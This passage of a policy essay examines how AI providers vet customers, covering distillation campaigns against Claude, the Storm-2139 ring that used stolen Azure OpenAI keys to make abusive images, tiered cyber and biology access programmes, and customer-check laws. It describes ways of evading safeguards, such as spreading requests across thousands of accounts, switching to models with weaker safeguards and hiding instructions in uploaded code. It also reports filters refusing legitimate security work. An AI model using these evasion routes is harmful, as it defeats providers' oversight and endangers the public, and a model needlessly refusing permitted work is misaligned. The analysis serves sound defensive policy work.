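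Anthropic argues that distillation is also a safety problem, because the copied model is unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards. It says its own research found that a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little on those subjects. Anthropic has commercial reasons to make this argument and also supports US export controls on advanced chips, but the argument doesn't depend on its motives. A more serious objection is that a company can also leave safeguards out of a model it trains without copying. Distillation would then make the danger arrive sooner rather than create it, though delaying the danger would still matter if the extra time let others prepare.

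It is hard to say how much time that would be. The three US agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' AI development and infer this partly from the scale of the campaigns, but the number of exchanges doesn't show how much of a model's ability came from them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure distillation's role in the wider Chinese industry.

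According to Just Security, OpenAI had similarly told the US House committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers. The September advisory recommends that AI companies, cloud services and gateways share information to detect campaigns spread across several of them, but it creates no duty to check customers.

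### Banning customers by who owns them

Anthropic refuses commercial access to customers in China and to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. It cites national security and, according to The Hacker News (2026), "legal, regulatory, and security risks". If the ban covered only customers in China, a company in Shenzhen could easily avoid it by opening an office in Singapore to buy the access.

To enforce the ban, Anthropic has to find out who controls a customer. Suppose a game studio in Singapore applies. Its registration number is genuine, and its director passes an ID check with a Singaporean passport. A holding company owns 60% of the studio, and a Shenzhen company owns 60% of the holding company. The Shenzhen company's indirect stake in the studio is only 36% (60% of 60%). But it controls both companies, because it can outvote the holding company's other shareholders, and the holding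 company can outvote the studio's.

A provider would have to look up the owners at each level, possibly in countries whose registers are private or unreliable. It would also have to repeat the check, because the studio could be sold a month after approval. Even then it might miss some Chinese owners. MiniMax's reseller had no obvious connection to MiniMax, and its legal name, address and registration number wouldn't have revealed one.

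The ban shuts out many people who have nothing to do with distillation. A hospital researcher in Chengdu can't buy Claude for any purpose. A Swedish manufacturer bought by a Chinese group would lose access too, even if all its staff work in Gothenburg and use Claude only to translate manuals. The ban hurts honest businesses most, because they disclose who owns them.

The ban also creates demand for resellers, because people in China who want Claude for ordinary work have to buy it unofficially. Their requests help hide those of the AI companies. If Anthropic sold to these people directly, distillation would probably be easier to detect. Anthropic might still reasonably keep the ban if it thinks the security risk of lifting it outweighs the benefits, including better detection.

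### Abusive images made with stolen keys

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' API keys to generate prohibited images through the Azure OpenAI Service, according to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025). Thieves had taken the keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. The complaint alleges that a group then built software that let other people use the keys, and that people used the software to make thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who hadn't consented.

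*Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (Microsoft, 2025) calls the group Storm-2139 and divides its members into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them; and users, who made the images. Providers often offered different levels of service at different prices.

Microsoft already restricted the service to customers who met its criteria, and required them to give accurate names and contact details. Stricter checks wouldn't have helped. If Microsoft had checked passports, ownership and finances at the Pennsylvania company, it would have found an honest business. A request that a thief sends with that company's key looks like one from the company, because by default the system accepts anyone who has the key.

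Microsoft says in its complaint that it doesn't know exactly how the group got all the keys. Masada is more specific in Microsoft's statement on the case, *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*, and says the group used customer credentials collected from public websites. Programmers sometimes publish code and forget that it contains a working key.

Microsoft advises customers to check code before publishing it, replace keys regularly, and use a login system instead of keys for finished products. Even if a company replaces its key every 90 days, a thief who takes it at a random moment can use it for 45 days on average. A key that expires after an hour would give the thief about 30 minutes. Providers can issue such short-lived keys to vetted users, or they could make them the default for everyone. A default would be more reliable than expecting thousands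 of small companies to follow advice, but developers would have to change software that relies on permanent keys.

Monitoring can limit the damage once someone has stolen a key. Microsoft may have discovered the group this way, though it doesn't say how long the abuse had lasted. But checks for prohibited content can miss thieves. Three of the seven unnamed users in the complaint had broken in without appearing to make anything prohibited. To find them, Microsoft would have had to notice something else, such as a sudden change in how an accounting firm's key was used.

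The owner of a stolen key could be suspended for what the thief does with it. Microsoft normally emails a customer about abuse and gives it a chance to explain, which would let an honest company discover the theft and replace its key, but it makes an exception for severe or repeated abuse. Microsoft also lets some approved customers turn off abuse monitoring to protect confidential data. It has checked these customers most carefully, but a theft from one of them could be harder to notice.

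### Taking the group to court

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a Virginia court. The court let it seize a website the group relied on. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It withheld the names of two people in the United States to avoid interfering with possible criminal cases, and said it was preparing to refer members of the group to police in several countries.

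A US court can't easily punish someone in Iran, but it can take away the group's ".org" web address because an organisation in Virginia manages those addresses. Microsoft used a similar approach in a separate case, alleging that the defendants had fraudulently obtained certificates that make software appear trustworthy and used them to disguise malware. The court barred the defendants from Microsoft's signing service and ordered two internet companies to prevent them from controlling a web address, according to internetcases.

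Microsoft says the seizure disrupted Storm-2139 and created a "powerful deterrent". Its evidence is that members speculated about the case online, blamed one another, and emailed Microsoft's lawyers to accuse other members. They also published the lawyers' personal information. This shows that the lawsuit worried some members, but not that people made fewer abusive images. To measure the effect, Microsoft would need to compare the number of stolen keys in use before and after the seizure. Its staff and outside lawyers also spent months on the case, which a small provider might not be able to afford.

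### How much a costlier account would change

In both cases, the evidence came from what happened after the accounts were opened. Anthropic's sign-up checks missed thousands of fraudulent accounts. Sign-up checks at either company may have stopped others, but this evidence wouldn't include them because an account refused at sign-up never sends any requests to investigate. Neither Anthropic nor Microsoft says how many similar attempts it stopped at that stage.

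Suppose stricter ID checks added $50 to the price of a fraudulent account, because a reseller had to pay someone to show their passport. Even if Alibaba had used 20,000 accounts, it would have paid an extra $1 million, or less than one cent for each of its 151 million exchanges. A company training a frontier model would probably pay that readily.

The same $50 would matter more to a company that spreads its requests across many accounts. Moonshot's 5,380 accounts would have cost an extra $269,000, or about 90 cents for each request it sent in those ten days. It could have lowered the cost per request by using the accounts for longer, or sent the same requests through 100 accounts for $5,000. But each of those 100 accounts would have sent 300 requests a day instead of five or six, giving Anthropic much more evidence about each one, and each ban would have removed 1% of the traffic instead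 of about 0.02%. So the main benefit of making accounts more expensive may be that monitoring works better.

If Anthropic alone made accounts more expensive, some of the fraudulent traffic would probably move to its competitors. Zhipu gave up trying to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model after the model's safeguards got in the way. Zhipu's employees switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because they thought those had weaker safeguards.

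A higher price wouldn't have stopped Storm-2139, which used accounts that other people had opened and paid for. It might make theft more common, because a working key is worth more to a thief when a new account is harder to get. A provider that makes accounts more expensive would also need to make keys harder to steal.

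## Vetted access to cybersecurity and biology capabilities

A hospital's security team may ask a model for a program that breaks into an old server, so the team can prove that a flaw is real before taking the server offline for repairs. A ransomware gang could send the same request word for word. A filter that checks only the request must allow both or block both. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore block much of this work for ordinary customers and relax their filters for customers they have checked.

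### What the filters block

According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, newly approved customers can test their access by asking for a working attack on a known flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. An account with the right approval may get an attack that runs only on the customer's own machine, while other accounts may be refused and offered a program that only detects the flaw.

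Anthropic's generally available models block most cybersecurity work, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports a test of the filters on Claude Opus 5.5 with 50 cybersecurity tasks. The filters blocked all 50 tasks for ordinary customers, 46 for customers in the lowest of Anthropic's three vetted tiers, and none for customers in the middle tier. In the middle tier, the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as with no safeguards. So if Anthropic lets the wrong firm into that tier, its filters will do little to stop this kind of work, and Anthropic has to rely on monitoring.

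OpenAI's tiers differ just as sharply. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is reserved for the higher tier, completed 95.0% of requests for advanced attacks, such as combining several flaws to break into a system, according to The Stack. The general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, or 2.0% with the lower tier's looser filters. The test didn't measure defensive work such as analysing malware, which is what the lower tiers are meant for.

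Filters also stop people who aren't doing offensive security work. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, Van de Meer (2026) describes how Claude's safeguards repeatedly interrupted him while he was tracking down a software crash. The filters scan everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text he never typed may have set them off. He still thinks the restriction is right, and says he would have worried more without it. To get it lifted, he showed a photo ID, described his work, and pointed Anthropic to his blog and public profiles.

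### From chosen partners to applications

Anthropic began by choosing the customers itself. On April 7, 2026, it announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release generally. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and says that more than 40 other organisations also got access.

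Hand-picking partners avoids most of the difficulty of vetting, because the identity of a company like Apple is already known. But it leaves out almost everyone who defends a network, including regional hospitals and water companies. Anthropic also ran a Cyber Verification Program (CVP) that security professionals could apply to join, but it covered only the less capable Opus and Sonnet models. In October, the company merged Glasswing and the CVP into a new CVP with three tiers, all of which include Mythos models, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Glasswing's members move into the top tier.

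OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak, which it split in August 2026 into a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for authorised attacks, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services*. By September, thousands of people at 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using it, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026).

### Anthropic's three tiers

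Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out these rules, as of December 2026:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
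| Proofs | ID or business check, description of the work | The same, plus evidence of testing work | Authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access doesn't allow |
| Approved users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Login and device security | Multi-factor login | Phishing-resistant login, company-controlled devices, background checks | The same, plus single sign-on and malware protection |
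| API keys | Replace every seven days; no long-lived keys from December 15 | Replace every seven days, or turn off | Replace every seven days, or turn off |
| Data retention | Required, with some exemptions | Required, with some exemptions | Required, with some exemptions |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Anthropic requires applicants for the upper two tiers to attest that they replace their API keys weekly, but in the set-up steps it instructs them to turn keys off. Turning them off is safer, because a stolen Red Team Access key would be worth far more than an ordinary key to a group like Storm-2139. From December 15, Defense Access customers also need a login method that resists phishing, such as a physical security key that doesn't work on a fake login page.

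Anthropic keeps customers' data so that it can investigate misuse. This policy excludes most customers who use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock from the programme, because Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of suspicious activity. Only organisations exempt from data retention can use the programme there.

Customers can also exceed the user limits by accident, because every administrator counts towards them. If an organisation goes over its limit, all its workspaces lose their vetted access. With a limit of 75, a company with 74 testers and two administrators would be one person over, and everyone would lose vetted access until it removed somebody.

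Anthropic forbids extortion, mass destruction of data and several other activities in every tier. It reviews each application for Specialized Access together with the US government. An applicant who asks for a higher tier but qualifies for a lower one gets the lower tier during the review. Refused applicants can reapply after seven days.

### Daybreak Blue and Red

OpenAI's rules are spread over several help pages:

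| | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Code review, malware analysis, incident response | Authorised attacks and vulnerability research |
| Who may apply | Adults, companies and governments | Businesses and other organisations, not individuals |
| Proofs | ID check for individuals; business check and OpenAI's own review for companies | Separate approval from Blue |
| User limit | None stated; administrators choose users | None stated; administrators choose users |
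| Account and key security | Individuals need a physical security key; companies use keys from an approved project | Single sign-on; by default, GPT-6 Cyber accepts API requests only from listed internet addresses |
| Data retention | No automatic exemption | No automatic exemption |
| Target review time | None stated | None stated |

OpenAI says a purchase or contract alone can't guarantee access. This is stricter than its early rule for o3, under which heavy spenders could skip an ID check. Approval for Red doesn't automatically include access to GPT-6 Cyber.

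Blue customers also can't use looser filters with OpenAI's newest models. A water company with Blue can run GPT-6 Sol with looser filters, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its ordinary filters unless the company has Red. Those who defend essential services with small teams, and so might benefit most from a better model, have to choose between the more capable model and the one with looser filters.

### Products built for customers

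Vetted access normally covers only an organisation's own security work. But many organisations have no staff who can test their defences, so they hire outside specialists. These specialists need permission to use the models on behalf of their clients.

Anthropic requires a separate approval for each service or product, and its rules depend on how much control the customer has over the model:

| What the seller offers | What the customer receives | Anthropic | OpenAI |
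|---|---|---|---|
| Managed service | Finished work that the seller's staff have reviewed | Accepts applications | Through its partner programme |
| Constrained product | Specific outputs, such as suggested patches, with no way to direct the model | Accepts applications, for Defense Access only | Through its partner programme |
| Product with open prompting | The model's answers to the customer's own requests | Not yet available | Not one of its two partner routes |

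Suppose a company sells a tool that uses Mythos to repair websites. A shop uploads its website's code, and the tool sends the model its own fixed instructions and shows the shop only the patches from the reply. The shop has no text box in which to ask for a break-in tool. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour happens when users can steer the model directly, and that the risk is much lower when they receive only a particular output. OpenAI's GPT-3 reviewers distrusted open-ended writing tools for much the same reason.

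A constrained product still lets the customer choose what to upload. An attacker could submit code stolen from a bank, or a free software library that thousands of companies use, and receive a list of its flaws. Even a patch would help the attacker, because comparing the code before and after shows where the flaw was. The attacker might also hide instructions to the model in the uploaded code. Anthropic's argument is still partly right, since turning a flaw into a working attack takes further skill. But that protection will weaken as other models get better at writing such attacks. Sellers could require customers to prove that they control a website before scanning it, as OpenAI does with the web domains of plugin developers.

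For a constrained product, Anthropic asks what the product does, who uses it and how customers interact with it. For a managed service, it asks who operates the model and what customers receive. Both types of application need a security contact and a named company officer who signs off. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week.

Anthropic mostly has to take the seller's word for how the product works, as OpenAI did with GPT-3 applications. A seller could add a text box a month after approval. Anthropic might notice, because it keeps the data from constrained products, which would then contain requests of every kind instead of thousands of near-identical instructions. Anthropic treats serving customers without approval as grounds for removal.

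A platform built on Claude can also give its customers a link to apply for Defense or Red Team Access in their own names, if they need to direct the model themselves. So people can use vetted capabilities through another company's product, provided Anthropic has vetted them as well as the company.

OpenAI bars ordinary Daybreak customers from building their access into products, reselling it or using it for security services they offer to others. Companies that want to sell such products or services have to join its Daybreak Cyber Partner Program. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names 16 partners, including IBM, Accenture, CrowdStrike and the specialist testing firm SpecterOps. By September, partners were offering more than 35 products and services. As with Anthropic's approved offerings, the partner keeps control of the model and doesn't give the customer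 access to it.

To join, a company registers its interest. OpenAI tells prospective partners that it will contact them if their plans suit the programme, then help them build and test their product and its safeguards. OpenAI presumably learns far more this way than Anthropic learns from an application. But OpenAI's engineers can't do this for thousands of small sellers, and the company doesn't promise applicants a place or a timetable. It says the safeguards "can include" identity checks, logging and human oversight, depending on the work, so outsiders can't be sure what every partner must do.

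### A small testing firm applies

Brightwater Testing, a hypothetical firm, has four testers who break into companies' networks with permission and report how they did it. The firm is three years old, and two of its testers hold recognised certificates in offensive security. It has no accreditation and has not been publicly credited with discovering a flaw.

Brightwater needs Red Team Access, which isn't open to individuals or to customers on Anthropic's Team plan. It opens an account on Claude Console, where developers manage API access, and an administrator submits the firm's registration number and shows a physical ID. A larger firm could then simply link to its accreditation. Brightwater instead has to supply all of the following:

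- a business registration at least a year old,
- public information about its testing services,
- evidence that at least two testers are certified, and
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

Brightwater also has to attest that it runs background checks, controls its testers' devices and restricts their outgoing network connections. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks but warns that reviews are taking longer because of high demand. If Brightwater already qualifies for Defense Access, it can use that while it waits.

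The approval covers only tests of Brightwater's own network. To do its job, the firm has to apply again for permission to offer break-in tests as a managed service. If Anthropic meets both targets, the whole process takes about three weeks.

A hotel chain then hires Brightwater. A tester uses Claude to look for a route from the reception computers to the payroll system, checks what it finds, and writes a report. The hotel receives the report but never prompts Claude or sees its raw output.

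The hotel likes the report and wants a website where its staff can ask the model further questions. Anthropic doesn't accept products like that yet. Brightwater could apply to sell a scanner that only suggests patches, but not one that carries out automated break-ins, because constrained products are limited to Defense Access.

At OpenAI, Brightwater could apply for Daybreak Red, complete a business check through Persona, and set up single sign-on. This access would again cover only internal work. To serve the hotel, Brightwater would have to register its interest in the partner programme and wait to see whether OpenAI contacts it.

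These rules seem reasonable for a firm that wants a tool for breaking into networks, but they are harder on small firms. If new devices and background checks cost $15,000 regardless of a firm's size, Brightwater would pay $3,750 per tester, while a firm with 75 testers would pay $200 per tester. A tester who works alone would have even more trouble, because the small-firm route requires two certified people. A one-person business would instead need something like an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw, in the business's own name.

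### Biology programmes

A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack can also ask the same question about a virus. Approval for cybersecurity work doesn't extend to biology at Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic keeps its biology safeguards on in every CVP tier, and OpenAI requires separate approval for its specialised biology models.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it announced a special access programme for life science research, which offered vetted institutions a less restricted model but still blocked weapons work. Anthropic invited biomedical research organisations to apply for access to Mythos 5.2 when it released the model in November 2026. In 2024, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks, had suggested that looser safeguards for trusted users be accompanied by vetting, secure access, monitoring, stored logs and an incident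 response plan.

Providers have good reasons to be stricter about biology than about cybersecurity. A company can sometimes patch a software flaw within hours, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes months at best. A university post is also weak evidence of how someone will use an answer, as Facebook learned from Kogan. A provider would do better to approve a specific project at a laboratory, ideally after the laboratory's own safety committee has reviewed the work.

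### Breaches, mistakes and delays

A small, unauthorized group in a private Discord channel got into Mythos Preview on the first day of Project Glasswing by guessing the model's web address, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group also used leaked information about the company's practices, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Fortune (2026). Bloomberg reported that the group was still using the model two weeks later, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

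If the report is right, the group got in through one of Anthropic's own suppliers, so careful selection of Glasswing's members did not keep it out. Vetting customers is of limited use unless a provider is equally careful with its contractors.

In OpenAI's best-documented failure, a technical fault in its verification process led it to remove access from some individual Daybreak Blue accounts, according to the company. OpenAI apologised and told the affected users to apply again, without guaranteeing that they would regain access. It didn't say how many people this affected or whether any of them should never have passed verification. Even if some shouldn't have, the rest lost a working tool through no fault of their own. OpenAI could have let them keep their access for a few weeks while it checked them again.

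Individuals also have to buy a physical security key, and not every key qualifies. Anyone whose account no longer has a qualifying key can lose access to Daybreak and have to repeat the identity check. The requirement is a sensible precaution against stolen accounts, and the cost is small for a professional, though it is a bigger nuisance for a volunteer who maintains free software.

As with OpenAI's ordinary ID checks, some applicants get stuck, and support staff can't overturn the result. One applicant wrote in *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that they had passed Persona's check but were then told four or five times to retry. They found Anthropic's process much clearer.

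Both companies warn that their models may still refuse legitimate security work from approved users. A refusal does little harm when someone is tidying up a report, but it could do serious harm during an attack, when a hospital has only hours to work out how the intruder got in.

OpenAI offers Daybreak only in some regions and won't approve accounts from anywhere else, however well qualified the applicant is.

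Vetted customers can also lose access for reasons unrelated to their conduct. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic presumably couldn't tell which of its customers' employees were American. Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, DW reported.

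Neither company appears to have published its approval rate, the number of applicants it wrongly refused, or how often approved users misuse their access. OpenAI's 2,000 approvals could have come from 2,500 applications, which would make the programme lenient, or from 20,000, which would make it very selective. The lack of reported misuse is mildly reassuring, but misuse could go unnoticed because a skilled attacker inside an approved firm would look a lot like the firm's other testers.

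The companies could measure some of this without revealing anything about real customers by hiring people to apply as invented firms, as Findley and colleagues did with shell companies. Some applicants would submit forged evidence, and others would have honest but unusual records. The results would show how easily a fraud gets approved and how often a small firm like Brightwater gets turned away.

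### The case for giving defenders a head start

The policy behind these programmes is called differential access. Shaun Ee, Chris Covino and colleagues proposed it in *Asymmetry by Design*, a June 2025 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They describe three approaches for increasingly dangerous capabilities: promoting access widely, managing it through checks, and denying it by default to all but a few. They argue that even in the strictest case, defenders should get access first, so that they can prepare before attackers get similar capabilities.

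Suppose attackers will be able to download a model as good as Mythos in nine months. If either everyone or nobody gets Mythos now, defenders and attackers will start searching for flaws at the same time. If only defenders get it, they will have nine months to find and repair flaws that attackers would otherwise exploit. This can work even if vetting doesn't keep every attacker out forever. Strict checks are also more worthwhile when the pool of applicants is narrow.

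The argument depends on defenders repairing the flaws they find. Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026. But only 217 of the 37,966 findings Anthropic had reported, or about 0.6%, were marked as fixed by November, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Between September and November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded 15 more fixes.

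Those records may leave out some repairs, particularly those that large companies made to their own products. VulnCheck also sells information about software flaws, so it isn't neutral. Even so, the gap is very large, and Anthropic (2026) itself says Glasswing has not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Finding a flaw gives the defender no advantage if it stays unrepaired for nine months. Paying people to write and check patches may now do more good than admitting more people to look for flaws.

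Critics of differential access can also point out that it favours already powerful companies. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes a new centre of power in which AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks were launch partners in Glasswing and are also in OpenAI's partner programme. A competing start-up might have a better product but no access to the models it needs. OpenAI advertises this advantage, telling prospective partners that they can "create differentiated offerings".

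Anthropic and OpenAI have both taken steps to address this objection. Anthropic says its verification programme has been free to join. Individuals can get Defense Access, and Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, with priority for organisations such as water companies, local governments and community banks. These measures help people who want to protect their own systems, but they do much less for a small company that wants to sell security to others. The objection is therefore strongest when developers need access to build products.

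Some favouritism was probably unavoidable in April, when Anthropic had a dangerous model and little time to choose who should get it first. Favouritism is harder to excuse once there are written criteria and an application form. Anthropic could let rejected firms appeal to someone outside the company, and both companies could publish how long they take to decide on applications from large and small firms. At Glasswing's launch, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might be best suited to run security projects on this scale. Such a body could also decide who gets access, and it would have no products to sell to applicants or their competitors.

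## Whether the law should require customer checks

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly decide for themselves which customers to check and can change their rules at any time. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring customer checks in a related industry, the cloud companies that rent out computers.

### The 2024 proposal for cloud companies

The proposal began as a response to foreign hackers who rented American servers, attacked American targets from them, and moved to new servers before investigators could find out who they were. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules requiring cloud companies to identify foreign customers. The work stalled early in the Biden administration after industry objected, according to *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024). President Biden revived it with an October 2023 order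 on AI, which added a requirement to report foreigners who train large models.

The duties in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) depended on the customer:

| Customer | What the cloud company would have to do |
|---|---|
| Anyone opening or holding an account | Collect a name, address, email address, phone number, source of payment and internet addresses |
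| Foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners | Verify their identity as well |
| Foreign customers training a large AI model that could help with hacking | Report the training run to the department |
| Foreign customers or countries the department had linked to hacking | Restrict or close accounts when ordered to |

The definition of a beneficial owner was close to the one US banks use. Companies could choose how to verify identities, as long as they formed a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. The department left out national identity numbers because it thought checking them would be too burdensome. A training report would have covered the computing power, the expected dates, the model, and the customer's security practices, including past breaches.

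The proposal covered free trials and American resellers. Cloud companies would also have had to make their foreign resellers check customers. A company could have applied for an exemption from the identity checks if it had a good enough programme for preventing abuse.

The weak point was determining which customers were foreign. If a hacker in Minsk entered a Chicago address and paid with a stolen American card, the cloud company could take them for an American and wouldn't have to verify their identity. The department asked whether the information it wanted collected would be enough to distinguish foreign customers from American ones. Verifying everyone would help, but it would put every American customer through a check aimed at foreigners.

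The AGORA database of AI laws lists the *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* as not enacted, and the department doesn't appear to have issued a final rule by December 2026. Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, which removed the instruction behind the training reports, but the identity checks rest on Trump's own 2021 order.

### Selling computing power and selling answers

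A duty to check people who rent enormous amounts of computing power is easier to design than a duty to check developers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed checks only for customers who use about as much computing power as it took to train the leading models of the time. It cites an estimate that training GPT-4 cost $50 million, so the checks would have covered only a handful of customers, all of whom could afford the paperwork.

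Cloud companies can apply such a threshold without looking at customers' data, because they bill by the hour for each chip. Biden's order set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. If each chip performs 4×10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, a customer would reach the threshold after about 69 million chip-hours, which is 10,000 chips running for more than nine months. The cloud company can add up the chip-hours from its invoices and start its checks well before then.

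Volume is a much weaker guide to the risk posed by a developer using a model. Someone who wants a single piece of working malware might spend under a dollar, while a harmless tutoring company might spend thousands. A law for model providers would therefore have to base its threshold on what a model can do, such as write attacks on software, and someone would have to decide which models can do it.

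On the other hand, a model provider can read the requests it receives. Cloud companies often can't see what their customers are doing, and some sell "confidential" services designed to prevent them from looking. Egan and Heim add that it can be hard to tell whether a customer is training a model or just running one. Identity is therefore a large part of what a cloud company can check. If lawmakers copied the cloud proposal for model providers, they would regulate identity checks and leave out monitoring, which has uncovered much more of the known misuse.

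Neither proposal would cover an ordinary API developer. The Commerce Department's definition covers services on which customers can run software of their own choice, and a company that sends questions to a hosted model isn't doing that. A provider that also rents out a machine for the model to run code on might be covered. Egan and Heim's scheme excludes running finished models, though they mention it as a possible subject for later policy.

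### What binds model providers now

A company can be liable under US sanctions law even if it serves a sanctioned customer by mistake. The law doesn't require providers to ask for passports, but this liability gives them a good reason to compare customers' names with the government's lists.

Export law has required less of cloud providers. In 2009, the Commerce Department decided that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its export rules. It has also held that a company isn't exporting software if foreigners use it on an American server without downloading it, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). This seems to apply to AI models offered through an API.

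The department narrowed this exception on November 19, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a company to get a licence before supplying advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule also covers companies based in Macau and in other countries under a US arms embargo. It applies to customers whose ultimate parent is based in any of these places, so a Singapore game studio with a parent in Shenzhen would count as Chinese. Data centres have to investigate their customers' ownership, and those already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

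The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, rates about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the work between two buildings. The rule covers computing power supplied "to or for" these companies, and lawyers may argue about whether that includes answers from a hosted model. Even if those answers count, a small developer's share of the computing power would be far below the threshold.

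The same rule abolished the export category for AI model files, which the department had said in 2025 it would not enforce. Another 2026 rule in the Federal Register allowed exports of certain advanced chips to China only if the recipient used "rigorous" customer checks to keep banned parties from using the chips remotely. American chip policy thus requires some foreign companies that run chips to check their customers, but it does not require this of American model providers.

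The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. They can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. The code lists limiting API access to vetted users as one example of a safety measure, alongside others such as filtering requests. Providers can therefore use vetting to meet their duties, but may be able to meet them in other ways.

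China has stricter identity requirements. Its rules on "deep synthesis", which covers AI-generated text, images and sound, took effect in January 2023. They require providers to verify users' real identities, for example through a phone number, an ID number or a company's registration code, and forbid them from letting unverified users publish through the service. Rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require providers to act against users who break the law and report them to the authorities. Checking a phone number is quick because Chinese phone companies already register their customers' identities, but it also helps the government trace people who use AI to write things it wants to censor.

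Congress is considering three main proposals on frontier AI. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would require large developers to publish descriptions of their models, manage risks, undergo independent audits and report incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since revised it. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). These main provisions mostly concern what a model can do and how its maker manages the risk, and none of them requires companies to vet customers.

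### Promises in company safety frameworks

Where the law doesn't require customer checks, a provider's own promises matter more. Twelve AI companies have published safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to prevent catastrophic harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these frameworks on 65 criteria taken mainly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

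These scores cover risk management in general, so they don't show how well each company vets customers. They also measure only what companies wrote down, and a company may do more than it promises. But Stelling and colleagues criticise vague wording that would be a problem for vetting too, since many companies say they "may consider" an important step or will take it "as appropriate". If a provider promises appropriate access controls, outsiders can't tell whether selling a hacking model to someone who showed only a credit card breaks that promise.

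California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation. The fines make the promises in these frameworks more meaningful, but they also give companies a reason to promise less. A provider that promises to verify every user of its strongest model could be fined for missing one, but it would be much harder to prove that a provider had broken a promise to make "reasonable" checks. A law that set minimum checks itself would avoid rewarding vaguer promises.

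### The case for a legal duty

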